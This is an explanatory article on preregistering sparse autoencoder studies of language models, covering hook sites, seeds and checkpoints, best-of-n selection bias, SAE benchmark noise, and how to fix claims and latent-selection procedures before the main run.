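# Preregistering a sparse autoencoder study: what to fix before the main run, and why

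## Sparse autoencoder studies and preregistration: what the terms mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts that a person might be able to interpret. Preregistration is the practice of publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting the data that will test them. It comes from medicine and psychology, and language model researchers have been slow to adopt it. SAE research particularly needs it because a study involves dozens of settings, few of which have an agreed default, and researchers can often try another setting within minutes or hours and see whether the result improves.

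### How an SAE study runs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that a stack of layers ("blocks") updates in turn. The list between blocks is called the residual stream, and the numbers at any point inside the model are called activations. An SAE study has to start by choosing a hook site, the exact tensor it takes activations from. For example, an OpenMOSS training guide uses "blocks.6.hook_resid_post" in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This site is the residual stream after block 6, which has 768 numbers per token.

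There is no standard site, and researchers have chosen different ones for sensible reasons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 of the much smaller GPT-2 small. They expected a late layer to hold many features without yet specialising in predicting the next token.

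Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, which the model stores as a direction in the space of activations. When there are more features than dimensions, these directions have to overlap. But if only a few features are present on any one token, a method that represents activations as sums of a few directions, such as an SAE, may still be able to separate them.

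The SAE has two layers. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder then adds up learned directions, weighted by z, to give an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights E and D and the offsets b and c. In the classic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write in much this form, training minimises

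‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large sample of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, times a coefficient λ that somebody has to choose: a larger λ buys a sparser z at the price of a worse reconstruction. The formula has a loophole. Halving every entry of z and doubling every column of D would leave x̂ as it was and halve the penalty. The classic version closes it by holding the columns of D at a fixed length, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each entry's penalty by the length of its column.

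A latent is one entry of z together with its column of D. Templeton and colleagues called latents "features", and some papers still do. A separate word is useful because researchers choose the number of latents, but nobody knows how many features a trained model has. Shi and colleagues also note that an SAE can split one of the model's features into several latents and still score well on the usual evaluations.

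The number of latents is the SAE's width. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually given as an average, and the λ term controls it only indirectly. Gao and colleagues therefore used an encoder that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero (TopK), so L0 equals k and the objective needs no penalty. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAELens training library, now labels both the λ-penalty and TopK designs "legacy". It recommends BatchTopK, which fixes the average L0 over a batch of tokens, or JumpReLU, which learns activation thresholds. As an example of a current set-up, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with a width of 16,384 and a target L0 of 32 on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8.

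Some latents stop firing during training, and researchers call these dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues, also counting over 10 million tokens, found up to 90% dead without countermeasures, and 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE with them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the held-out text, which is 5,000 tokens long in the paper's main setting. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens and count as alive, but it would probably not fire in 5,000 and would then count as dead. If researchers plan to exclude dead latents but don't specify how many tokens a latent must go without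 firing, they can still change the result later by choosing that number.

After training, a researcher typically interprets a latent by collecting passages that activate it and describing what they have in common. Karvonen and colleagues automate this with a language model, which writes the description and then uses it to predict which passages in a fresh mix of activating and random ones will activate the latent. The latent's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that a latent has specificity, meaning that the described concept is reliably present when the latent is active, and influence on behaviour, meaning that changing the latent's activation by hand changes the model's output in a relevant way. Their best-known example fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other bridges and monuments. They report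 choosing this latent, and the three shown with it, for their straightforward interpretations.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a named property from the activations, and a successful one supports a claim near the bottom. A claim near the top needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

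### Two kinds of checkpoint, three kinds of seed

"Checkpoint" has two meanings in this work. The first is a saved copy of the studied language model's weights from one point in its training. Developers may publish many of these. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 154 checkpoints for each run of the Pythia models: one at step 0, then closely spaced ones up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each checkpoint is a model revision, and choosing one determines which model the study is about.

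The SAE is trained separately, on activations from a frozen language model, and the weights saved during that training are SAE checkpoints. Karvonen and colleagues scored theirs at 0, 5 million, 15 million, 50 million, 150 million and 500 million tokens and found that many metrics had reached most of their final level by 50 million. Because both the language model and the SAE have checkpoints, "the checkpoint at step 1,000" could mean a barely trained language model or a barely trained SAE on a fully trained model. A plan to use "the final checkpoint" specifies at most one of the two.

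A seed is the number used to start a program's random-number generator, so a second run with the same seed can repeat the first.

- The model's seed sets the language model's initial weights and the make-up of its training batches. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, which with the originals gives ten seeds per size. Training mostly followed the same course, but two of the runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with spikes in their loss. Even between ordinary runs the agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).
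- The SAE's seed sets the SAE's initial weights and the order in which activations reach it. Software may split this in two: the OpenMOSS guide gives the shuffling of activations a seed of its own. It also affects which latents appear, the problem that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes up.
- The evaluation's seed decides which test items the scoring program draws, for example the activating and random passages in the automated test described above.

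Results from five SAE seeds on one Pythia run show how much SAE training varies, but not what a second Pythia run would give. Recording the seeds also doesn't settle how many to run. For example, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), a preprint with a published preregistration document, derives all its randomness from one master seed. This makes the work repeatable but doesn't show how much another master seed would change the outcome.

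### Preregistration and what it restrains

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces preregistration to clinical trials, whose American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychologists adopted it after a crisis of confidence in their field's findings. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that 97% of the published studies it repeated had originally found a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the repeats. Websites such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted made it easy to file a time-stamped plan. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, brought the idea to natural language processing, with lists of questions for authors to answer in advance about hypotheses, measures, parameter settings, data splits and analysis. They found just four papers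 that mentioned preregistration in the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's papers.

A preregistered plan limits what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the choices about data, exclusions, measures and analysis that a team could reasonably make in more than one way. P-hacking is searching through those choices for a significant result. HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis drawn from the results as though it came before them. Neither requires bad faith. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher may run only one analysis but would have run another had the data looked different. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, see the same problem in deep learning when researchers search over training settings until they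 get the result they want. They suggest that researchers state the search space, or at least the method of selection, beforehand.

An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers fixed it before they saw the results, and exploratory if they did not. Exploration needs no preregistration, since its purpose is to find out what might be worth testing. If someone browses a few thousand latents and finds one that seems to fire on legal disclaimers, that finding is exploratory. To run a confirmatory test, the researcher first writes down the description, the metric and the score that would count as success, and then runs the latent on text that nobody has examined. A paper can include both kinds of work if it labels them correctly.

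### When another run costs almost nothing

Vaccaro's 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning concerns experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants. Vaccaro argues that the risk of a hidden search, where an author tries configurations that the finished paper may not mention, depends on how easy it is to do another run and how many defensible ways there are to set it up. Experiments on people can be set up in many ways, but recruitment, payment and ethics review make each variant hard to run. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to vary. Agent experiments are easy to rerun and can be set up in many ways. Others have taken the ease of rerunning experiments as a reason not to preregister.

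Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much the choice of configuration can matter when studying anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The design crossed nine models from three families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 specifications in total. Each produced an anchoring index, where zero means no effect and a positive value means a pull towards the anchor; human subjects typically fall between 0.3 and 0.6. The index ranged from strongly negative (a reversed effect) to above 1.0. An author could pick three models from that range and truthfully report that all of them show human-like anchoring.

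Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative, and it should be read as no more than that. Some of the spread is presumably real, since nine models may well differ in how far an anchor moves them, and the extremes of 2,430 estimates will include some noise. The simulation makes a good case that the choice of specification can decide the conclusion, but it does not measure how often authors have exploited this, knowingly or not.

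The argument applies in part to model internals, where evaluation is also quick. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) puts six SAEBench evaluations of SAEs with about 16,000 latents at roughly 2 to 18 minutes each on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, or 54 minutes for all six, after a one-time set-up. Karvonen and colleagues built a public suite of over 200 SAEs, so anyone can switch to another SAE, latent or metric without training anything. Training takes longer. Decode Research estimates that a "decent" SAE takes hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, and few teams could easily repeat the 34-million-latent run on Claude 3 Sonnet. Vaccaro's worry therefore applies most strongly after training, when researchers choose metrics, exclusions and latents, and a seed or SAE checkpoint if they have several.

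Most of the general entries in Vaccaro's catalogue of degrees of freedom apply to SAE studies with little change, including the model version, the number of samples, the exclusion rules, unreported pilots and the choice of metric. The choice of metric can make a large difference. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the SAE scored 98.2% on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero. By their preferred measure, the same substitution raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The entries on sampling temperature, refusals, retries and tools don't apply to reading activations, but a study that uses a language model to judge its latents must also choose the judge's version and prompt. SAE studies also have settings that agent experiments don't: the hook site, the width, the sparsity, the SAE's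 seed and checkpoint, and the definition of a dead latent.

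## How choosing a seed or checkpoint after the results distorts a claim

Suppose a team trains the same SAE from ten seeds, scores all ten on one benchmark and reports the highest score. The claim can be wrong even if every number in the paper is correct, because the best of ten runs scores above the average run whether or not the seed affects quality. The size of the error depends on how many runs the team chose from, how much the scores vary, and why they vary.

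### The best of n scores

Call a fixed set of training choices, with only the seed left open, a recipe. Take n runs of one recipe and treat their scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The highest score falls below some value t only if all n scores do, so

P(best ≤ t) = Φ((t − μ)/s)ⁿ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Differentiating this gives the density of the best score, and averaging over that density gives

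E[best] = μ + eₙs, with eₙ = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density. For one run eₙ is 0. For 3, 5, 10 and 20 runs it is about 0.85, 1.16, 1.54 and 1.87. Most of the damage therefore comes early: three seeds already give almost half of what twenty give, and going from ten to twenty adds only a third of a standard deviation.

Selection also produces false positives. Suppose a new recipe is no better than the baseline, and the team tests each of its n seeds against the baseline at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for 5 seeds, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. In practice the tests often share a single baseline run, and if that run happened to score low, every seed of the new recipe looks good by comparison. With normally distributed scores, the chance is then between 5% and the figure from the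 formula.

Giving the baseline ten seeds as well, and comparing best with best, removes the bias only if both recipes' scores vary equally from seed to seed. If the recipes have the same mean score but standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.010, the more variable recipe's best score out of ten will be about 0.008 higher on average.

### Why ten checkpoints are not ten tries

A single training run can produce dozens of SAE checkpoints, and choosing among them is also a search, though a weaker one. An SAE's weights barely change between 480 million and 500 million training tokens, especially if the learning rate is falling by then, so the two checkpoints have almost the same strengths and weaknesses. If the team scores both on the same test items, any luck in which items were selected also affects both scores in much the same way.

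To see how much this matters, suppose that any two of the n scores have correlation ρ. Each score is then a common part plus a part of its own. The common part moves all the candidates together and can't affect which one wins. The part of its own has standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), so the best checkpoint exceeds the mean by

eₙs√(1 − ρ)

With ten checkpoints and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.49s, where s is the spread across separate training runs. That is slightly less than the 0.56s from choosing between two independent runs. If the spread is instead estimated from the scatter of the ten checkpoints themselves, it already accounts for the correlation and needs no further reduction.

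The equal correlation is a simplification, because real checkpoints become less alike the further apart they are. The average score also usually rises with training, so preferring a late checkpoint to a very early one is mostly sound. Choosing by score becomes a problem once the average levels off, because the remaining differences between checkpoints are mostly noise. This plateau can begin early in training, as it did in Karvonen and colleagues' runs.

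### Real differences and measurement noise

The standard deviation s mixes two things. SAEs trained from different seeds differ, and some really are better on the benchmark than others. The benchmark also has randomness of its own, such as which latents it samples and how its probes are trained, so the same SAE gets a slightly different score each time. If the two parts are independent, their variances add:

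s² = (real spread)² + (measurement noise)²

If the real spread is 0.008 and the measurement noise is 0.006, then s = √(0.000064 + 0.000036) = 0.010, and the best of ten seeds should look 1.54 × 0.010 ≈ 0.015 better than the recipe's average. The real spread accounts for 64% of the variance and, under the normal model, 64% of the expected lead. If the team measures the winning SAE again with fresh randomness, the SAE should keep about 0.010 of its lead. If the team trains another SAE from a new seed, the expected lead is zero, because the new seed is another draw from the same recipe.

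| Seeds tried | Apparent lead of the best | Lead when the same SAE is measured again | Expected lead of a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0 |

"This SAE is good" and "this recipe is good" are different claims that need different evidence. The first is about a particular set of weights that other people can download. It may be true of a selected SAE, and a fresh measurement of that SAE will test it. The second is about what other people will get by following the same instructions. Measuring the selected SAE again, however carefully, provides very little evidence for this second claim. The evidence for it is the average over all the seeds, including those with poor results.

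Separating measurement noise from real differences between SAEs takes two sets of runs. Scoring one SAE several times with different evaluation seeds estimates the measurement noise. Scoring several SAEs trained with different seeds, once each, estimates s. Subtracting the first variance from the second leaves the variance due to real differences. The estimates are rough with few runs; with five, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

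### How the effect grows with the number of seeds

Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, made seed selection a well-known problem in computer vision by scanning up to 10,000 seeds for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Accuracy varied little overall, but Picard found it surprisingly easy to find a seed that did much better or much worse than average. This is consistent with the formula above, which puts the expected best of 10,000 draws nearly four standard deviations above the mean.

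*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) is a much broader study, covering 2,047 tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. Roth compared the AUC from a sound and a flawed version of the same evaluation on each dataset. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. One of the flaws was reporting the best seed instead of the average, and Roth varied the number of seeds from 5 to 100 on 1,965 of the datasets. The last column below is a check on the best-of-n rule, using a single standard deviation of 0.0105 chosen to fit the results.

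| Seeds tried | Inflation, logistic regression | Inflation, random forest | Best-of-n rule, s = 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Logistic regression shows no inflation because its training reaches the same solution from every seed. For random forests, Roth fits the five averages with a logarithmic curve, which he describes as empirical rather than derived. The best-of-n rule fits the averages equally well to three decimals and has only one free parameter, so the growth probably comes only from taking the maximum over more seeds.

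The size of the effect is less certain than its shape. In another of Roth's experiments, the inflation from choosing the best of ten seeds was 0.045, almost three times the figure in the table. Roth also reports that seed inflation disappears on large datasets: it averages 0.059 at 2,000 rows, 0.007 at 5,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. Roth expects it to shrink with the square root of the number of rows, but that would leave 0.037 at 5,000. The drop coincides with a switch from 239 datasets to a smaller group of 152 larger ones, which may explain part of it. Before collecting the data, Roth predicted that the inflation would level off above zero, and counts this among the study's failed predictions.

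Choosing between different kinds of model gave a different result. When Roth picked the best of ten configurations by their test scores, the inflation was 0.040 across all the datasets and still 0.039 at 10,000 rows. Roth estimated that about 90% of the first figure was noise, while about 90% of the second was real, since random forests do beat logistic regression on many of these datasets. The calculation assumes that seeds differ only by noise. That would be a poor assumption for SAEs, which can differ from seed to seed in the latents they learn as well as in their scores.

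Roth also found the same inflation, 0.013, when picking from 1, 5 or 11 algorithms. Roth attributes this to algorithms scored on the same data making similar errors, so that together they amount to about one independent try. This explanation agrees with the formula for checkpoints, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the inflation was already 0.013 with one algorithm, when there was nothing to choose from. Some constant difference between the two procedures seems a likelier cause.

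### How much SAE benchmark scores move

Tabular classifiers can show how selection bias grows, but its size in an SAE study depends on how noisy SAE metrics are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who is also an author of SAEBench, measured that noise for six of the SAEBench evaluations. The paper is a preprint, and its code and trained SAEs are public.

The first experiment kept the SAE fixed. Chanin took a public SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection for Google's Gemma models, and ran each evaluation on it five times with different seeds. The evaluations were:

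- sparse probing, which predicts a property of the text from only k latents, and sae-probes, a version with 113 datasets where the default has 5
- automated interpretation, which scores a language model's descriptions of latents
- RAVEL, which edits latents to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a probe on biased data and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents most associated with it
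- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks that the damage to other probes is smaller.

SCR and TPP have versions that remove from 2 to 500 latents. The table shows selected results. The last column applies the best-of-n rule to Chanin's standard deviations to show how much someone would gain by scoring this one SAE ten times and reporting the best score.

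| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
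| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.034 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.032 |

The gain is negligible for sae-probes but is a third of the score for TPP with 50 latents, even though the SAE is unchanged. Chanin repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, one each for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B (RAVEL works only on the Gemma ones), and found a broadly similar pattern, although individual standard deviations could differ by a factor of two or more. The reseeding took about 40 hours on one H100 processor, so a team can feasibly measure the noise on its own SAE instead of relying on a figure from another one.

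The smallest reliable difference is Chanin's threshold for telling two SAEs apart when each has been scored once. It is 2.78 × √2 ≈ 3.93 standard deviations. The √2 is there because the difference between two scores has twice the variance of one score, and the 2.78 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom because the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs. Chanin gives lower thresholds for averages, 1.6 standard deviations with three evaluation seeds per SAE and 1.0 with five, but the formula printed with them gives about 2.3 and 1.5. Using the smaller numbers in a plan would mean accepting differences that noise could easily produce.

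The threshold also accounts only for measurement noise in one comparison chosen in advance. A gap above it suggests that two particular SAEs differ on the benchmark, but doesn't show that their recipes differ. The threshold is too lenient when one of the SAEs was picked as the best of several runs.

In the second experiment, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B activations for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored up to 28 checkpoints of each. Reconstruction error separated the four cleanly. The scores for sae-probes, sparse probing and automated interpretation rose during training, but with more jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The typical gap between the four SAEs was only 1.8 times the jitter for automated interpretation, and about equal to the jitter for RAVEL's "cause" score. Chanin likens picking a winner from one checkpoint to a coin flip for the weakest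 metrics, including these two.

SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents got worse as training went on. On two of the four SAEs, SCR also fell at its standard setting of 10 latents. Anyone who chose the checkpoint with the highest SCR score would tend to pick an undertrained SAE, and measuring again would confirm the choice because that checkpoint really does score higher on SCR. Chanin also tested the metrics on artificial activations whose true features are known. On these, SCR with 500 latents had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Selecting seeds on such a metric can favour the poorer SAEs, which is worse than exaggerating a result. Chanin recommends not using SCR or TPP at all.

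The third experiment is the closest to usual practice in SAE papers. Chanin compared four close variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of latents that must each reconstruct the activation on their own. The variants differed in a single setting, and Chanin trained each from three seeds, making 12 runs of 300 million tokens. On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best under each seed. The nine included SCR and TPP at their standard settings, sparse probing with one latent, and one version of sae-probes, the most reliable family in the audit. On any of these nine metrics, two teams that each ran only one of the seeds would have reported different winners if they had used different seeds.

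This result is striking, but Chanin warns against reading much into the count. If each seed picked one of four variants at random, all three picks would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%. That would be about 13 of the 34 metrics, more than the nine observed. The agreements are more informative, because all three seeds agreed on another nine metrics and chance would produce only about two (one in sixteen). More than half of those nine agreements come from the basic group of metrics, which covers reconstruction and live latents. The metrics overlap too much for a formal test on these counts, but some real differences between the variants exist, and most of the other metrics are poor at detecting them.

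Chanin provides better evidence by dividing the variation in each metric's scores into shares due to the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints. For sparse probing with one latent, these shares were 5%, 71% and 24%. For SCR with 10 latents, they were 9%, 45% and 46%. Only seven metrics had a variant share above 20%, a level that pure noise reached in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. The shares are imprecise because three seeds is the minimum for such a split. The checkpoint share also includes real improvement during training, and all the SAEs in these two training experiments read from one layer of one language model. Still, for sparse probing with one latent, differences between single runs of the variants would mostly be due to the seed.

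### When choosing a seed is legitimate

Some researchers argue that people should choose among seeds more often. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that the seed should be tuned like the learning rate, using validation data, which is set aside for making such choices. He considers it risky to fix one arbitrary seed, because that is likely to understate how well a design can perform. He also considers it safe to combine models from several seeds or to use seeds to measure a method's sensitivity.

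This is a good reply as long as the reported score comes from a separate test set. In the example above, a team that picks the best of ten SAEs on validation data and scores it once on independent test data should see a lead of about 0.010, the SAE's real advantage, because the noise that helped it get picked doesn't carry over. The team may still make the claim only about that SAE, unless it redefines the recipe as "train ten and keep the best on validation data". Anyone who follows that longer recipe can expect the 0.010 too, but has to do ten training runs, and a fair comparison would allow the baseline the same ten.

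Bethard also objects to comparing two designs by varying only the seed. Because the learning rate and every other setting stay fixed, such a comparison samples only a narrow range of the results each design can produce. This doesn't matter if the claim is only about those exact settings, but varying the seed alone can't support a claim that one SAE design beats another in general, however many seeds are used. Bethard read 85 natural language processing articles that mentioned random seeds and judged 48 of them risky, half for using a single fixed seed and half for comparing models by varying only the seed. The count is one person's reading of one set of search results, and Bethard calls it illustrative.

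Checkpoints can follow the same rule as seeds. In *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays*, Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026) trained a different kind of autoencoder, on recordings of brain tissue, in six stages. They name the score used to select the checkpoint at each stage, in five cases a validation score, and compare their model with others on stretches of the same recordings set aside for testing. Their code release also lists which checkpoint they kept at each stage and how they selected it. Such a rule has to hold even if another checkpoint does better on the test data. Switching to that checkpoint would turn the test set into a second validation set and leave the paper without an independent score.

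Reporting the best seed is right when the claim is that suitable latents exist, because one example is enough to illustrate it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a group of ReLU latents can exactly pick out a concept if and only if no other data lie inside, or come arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region around it. To illustrate this existence claim, they trained SAEs from ten seeds on artificial two-dimensional data and reported the best. For a concept surrounded by others, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven.

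The best seed shows that training can find such latents, but not how often it does. Zhang and colleagues say that their theory is about what SAEs can represent, not whether training finds those representations, so ten failed seeds wouldn't have refuted it. To study how the regions covered by different latents overlap and nest in trained SAEs, they pooled all ten seeds instead of selecting one.

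## Stating the claim and the rule that will decide it

Nobody can preregister an answer to "Do language models trained from different seeds learn the same features?" without first deciding what counts as the same. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared SAEs from copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and got two opposite answers. 98% of latents had a decoder column that matched one in another copy's SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But when McCann ran one copy's activations through another copy's SAE, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. McCann's explanation is that each copy stores its activations in a randomly rotated coordinate system. This can't be the whole story, because such a rotation should have spoiled the match between the decoder columns too.

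A team can turn its question into a claim that can fail by naming the measurement, the direction and size of the expected effect, and a result that would count against it. McCann set four numeric pass marks before the analysis, and argues that this prevents anyone from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. However, three of the four could not fail on the main model. One compared the explanation's weights with the model's, but McCann had built the explanation from those same weights, so the comparison gave zero by construction. Two others compared quantities that were mathematically almost identical. The only real test was of behaviour, and its result was 1.74 times the limit. McCann discloses all this, and the other three pass marks did fail when applied across seeds. A team can catch this problem before the freeze by describing, for each pass mark, a plausible result that would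 miss it.

### What evidence each kind of claim needs

| Claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one of these ten SAEs has a latent that detects legal disclaimers | One SAE that passes on data not used to find the latent | All ten fail |
| Recipe | SAEs trained this way usually have such a latent | The average over every SAE in the seed grid | An average clearly below the threshold |
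| Comparison | Recipe A gives better disclaimer latents than recipe B | The difference on the same test items, over several seeds of each | A difference too small to matter, or a reversed one |
| Causal | The latent makes the model write disclaimers | A change in output when the researcher changes the latent | No more change than a matched control produces |

An existence claim needs a limit on the search. "Some SAE has this latent" can never fail, because the next SAE might have it.

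For a claim about what a training recipe usually does, the plan has to define "usually". If nine seeds score 0.91 and one scores 0.60, nine of the ten clear a bar of 0.90, but the average of all ten, 0.879, does not. The plan has to say whether the share of seeds that pass or the average decides the claim. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released many copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds, recommends comparing training procedures by their average over seeds, with an interval that reflects the choice of both seeds and test items. Seeds matter for SAEs because, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different features.

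A comparison can also aim to show that one recipe is no worse than another. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show this, because a small study will usually find none whether or not a real difference exists. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether training a model against a flawed set of automatic checks reduces its ability. Before any pilot, its plan set a margin of 1.5 percentage points and required the upper end of the interval for the reduction to fall below that margin.

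For causal claims, it isn't enough that a latent fires when the behaviour occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why. Let F(x) be the model's output when the activation at the hook site is x, and let v be a direction at right angles to every difference between the observed activations. Now consider a second function,

G(x) = F(x) + v·(x − x₁)

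where x₁ is one of the observed activations. F and G agree on every observed activation, so any correlation or probe computed from those observations comes out the same for both. But if a researcher shifts the activation by u, the two outputs differ by v·u, which can have any size and either sign. The observations alone therefore can't settle what the shift will do. With the model to hand, though, the researcher can make the change and see.

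Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of an answer, in four pairs of models and SAEs. Where removal had an effect, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from linear probes. The low figure need not mean that the probes predicted the wrong sign, because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that never fires there. In one example, chosen afterwards, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish" as the language spoken in Turkey, while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A plan for a causal claim should therefore fix the intervention (setting the latent to zero, setting it to its average or adding a multiple of its direction), its strength, the tokens it applies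 to, the output measured and the control.

### Choosing latents that do not exist yet

A latent's number means nothing until training ends, and latent 4,312 from one seed has no particular relation to latent 4,312 from another. A team that trains its own SAEs can't name the latents it will test, so it has to preregister a procedure for finding them. For the claim about legal disclaimers, the procedure could be:

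1. Before training, put 100 disclaimers and 100 other legal passages in a selection set, and the same numbers in a test set. No document contributes to both.
2. In each finished SAE, drop any latent that fires on fewer than 10 selection passages.
3. Score each passage by the latent's highest activation on any token, and compute the latent's AUC for telling disclaimers from other passages in the selection set.
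4. Choose the latent with the highest AUC. If several tie, choose the lowest-numbered.
5. Record the choice, then compute that latent's AUC once on the test set. This is the SAE's result, even if another latent would have scored higher.
6. If step 2 leaves no latents, the SAE's result is 0.5, the chance level.

Step 6 keeps failures in the average. Dropping those SAEs would change the claim to one about SAEs that already have a candidate latent.

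The separate test set is essential because step 4 takes the best of thousands of scores. With 100 passages of each kind, the AUC of an unrelated latent varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If an SAE had 16,384 independent latents of this kind, the best one would score, on average, about 0.66 on the selection set and 0.5 on the test set. Correlated or rarely active latents would lower the first figure somewhat.

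Guo and colleagues used this kind of split, choosing latents on 7,063 prompts and measuring every intervention on another 1,755. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead describes picking eight latents by eye for their interpretability, then removing each one only on the 50 test-set image patches that activated it most. Those same patches had been used to find the latent. This can illustrate what a latent does when it is most active, but it does not estimate the latent's effect on new images.

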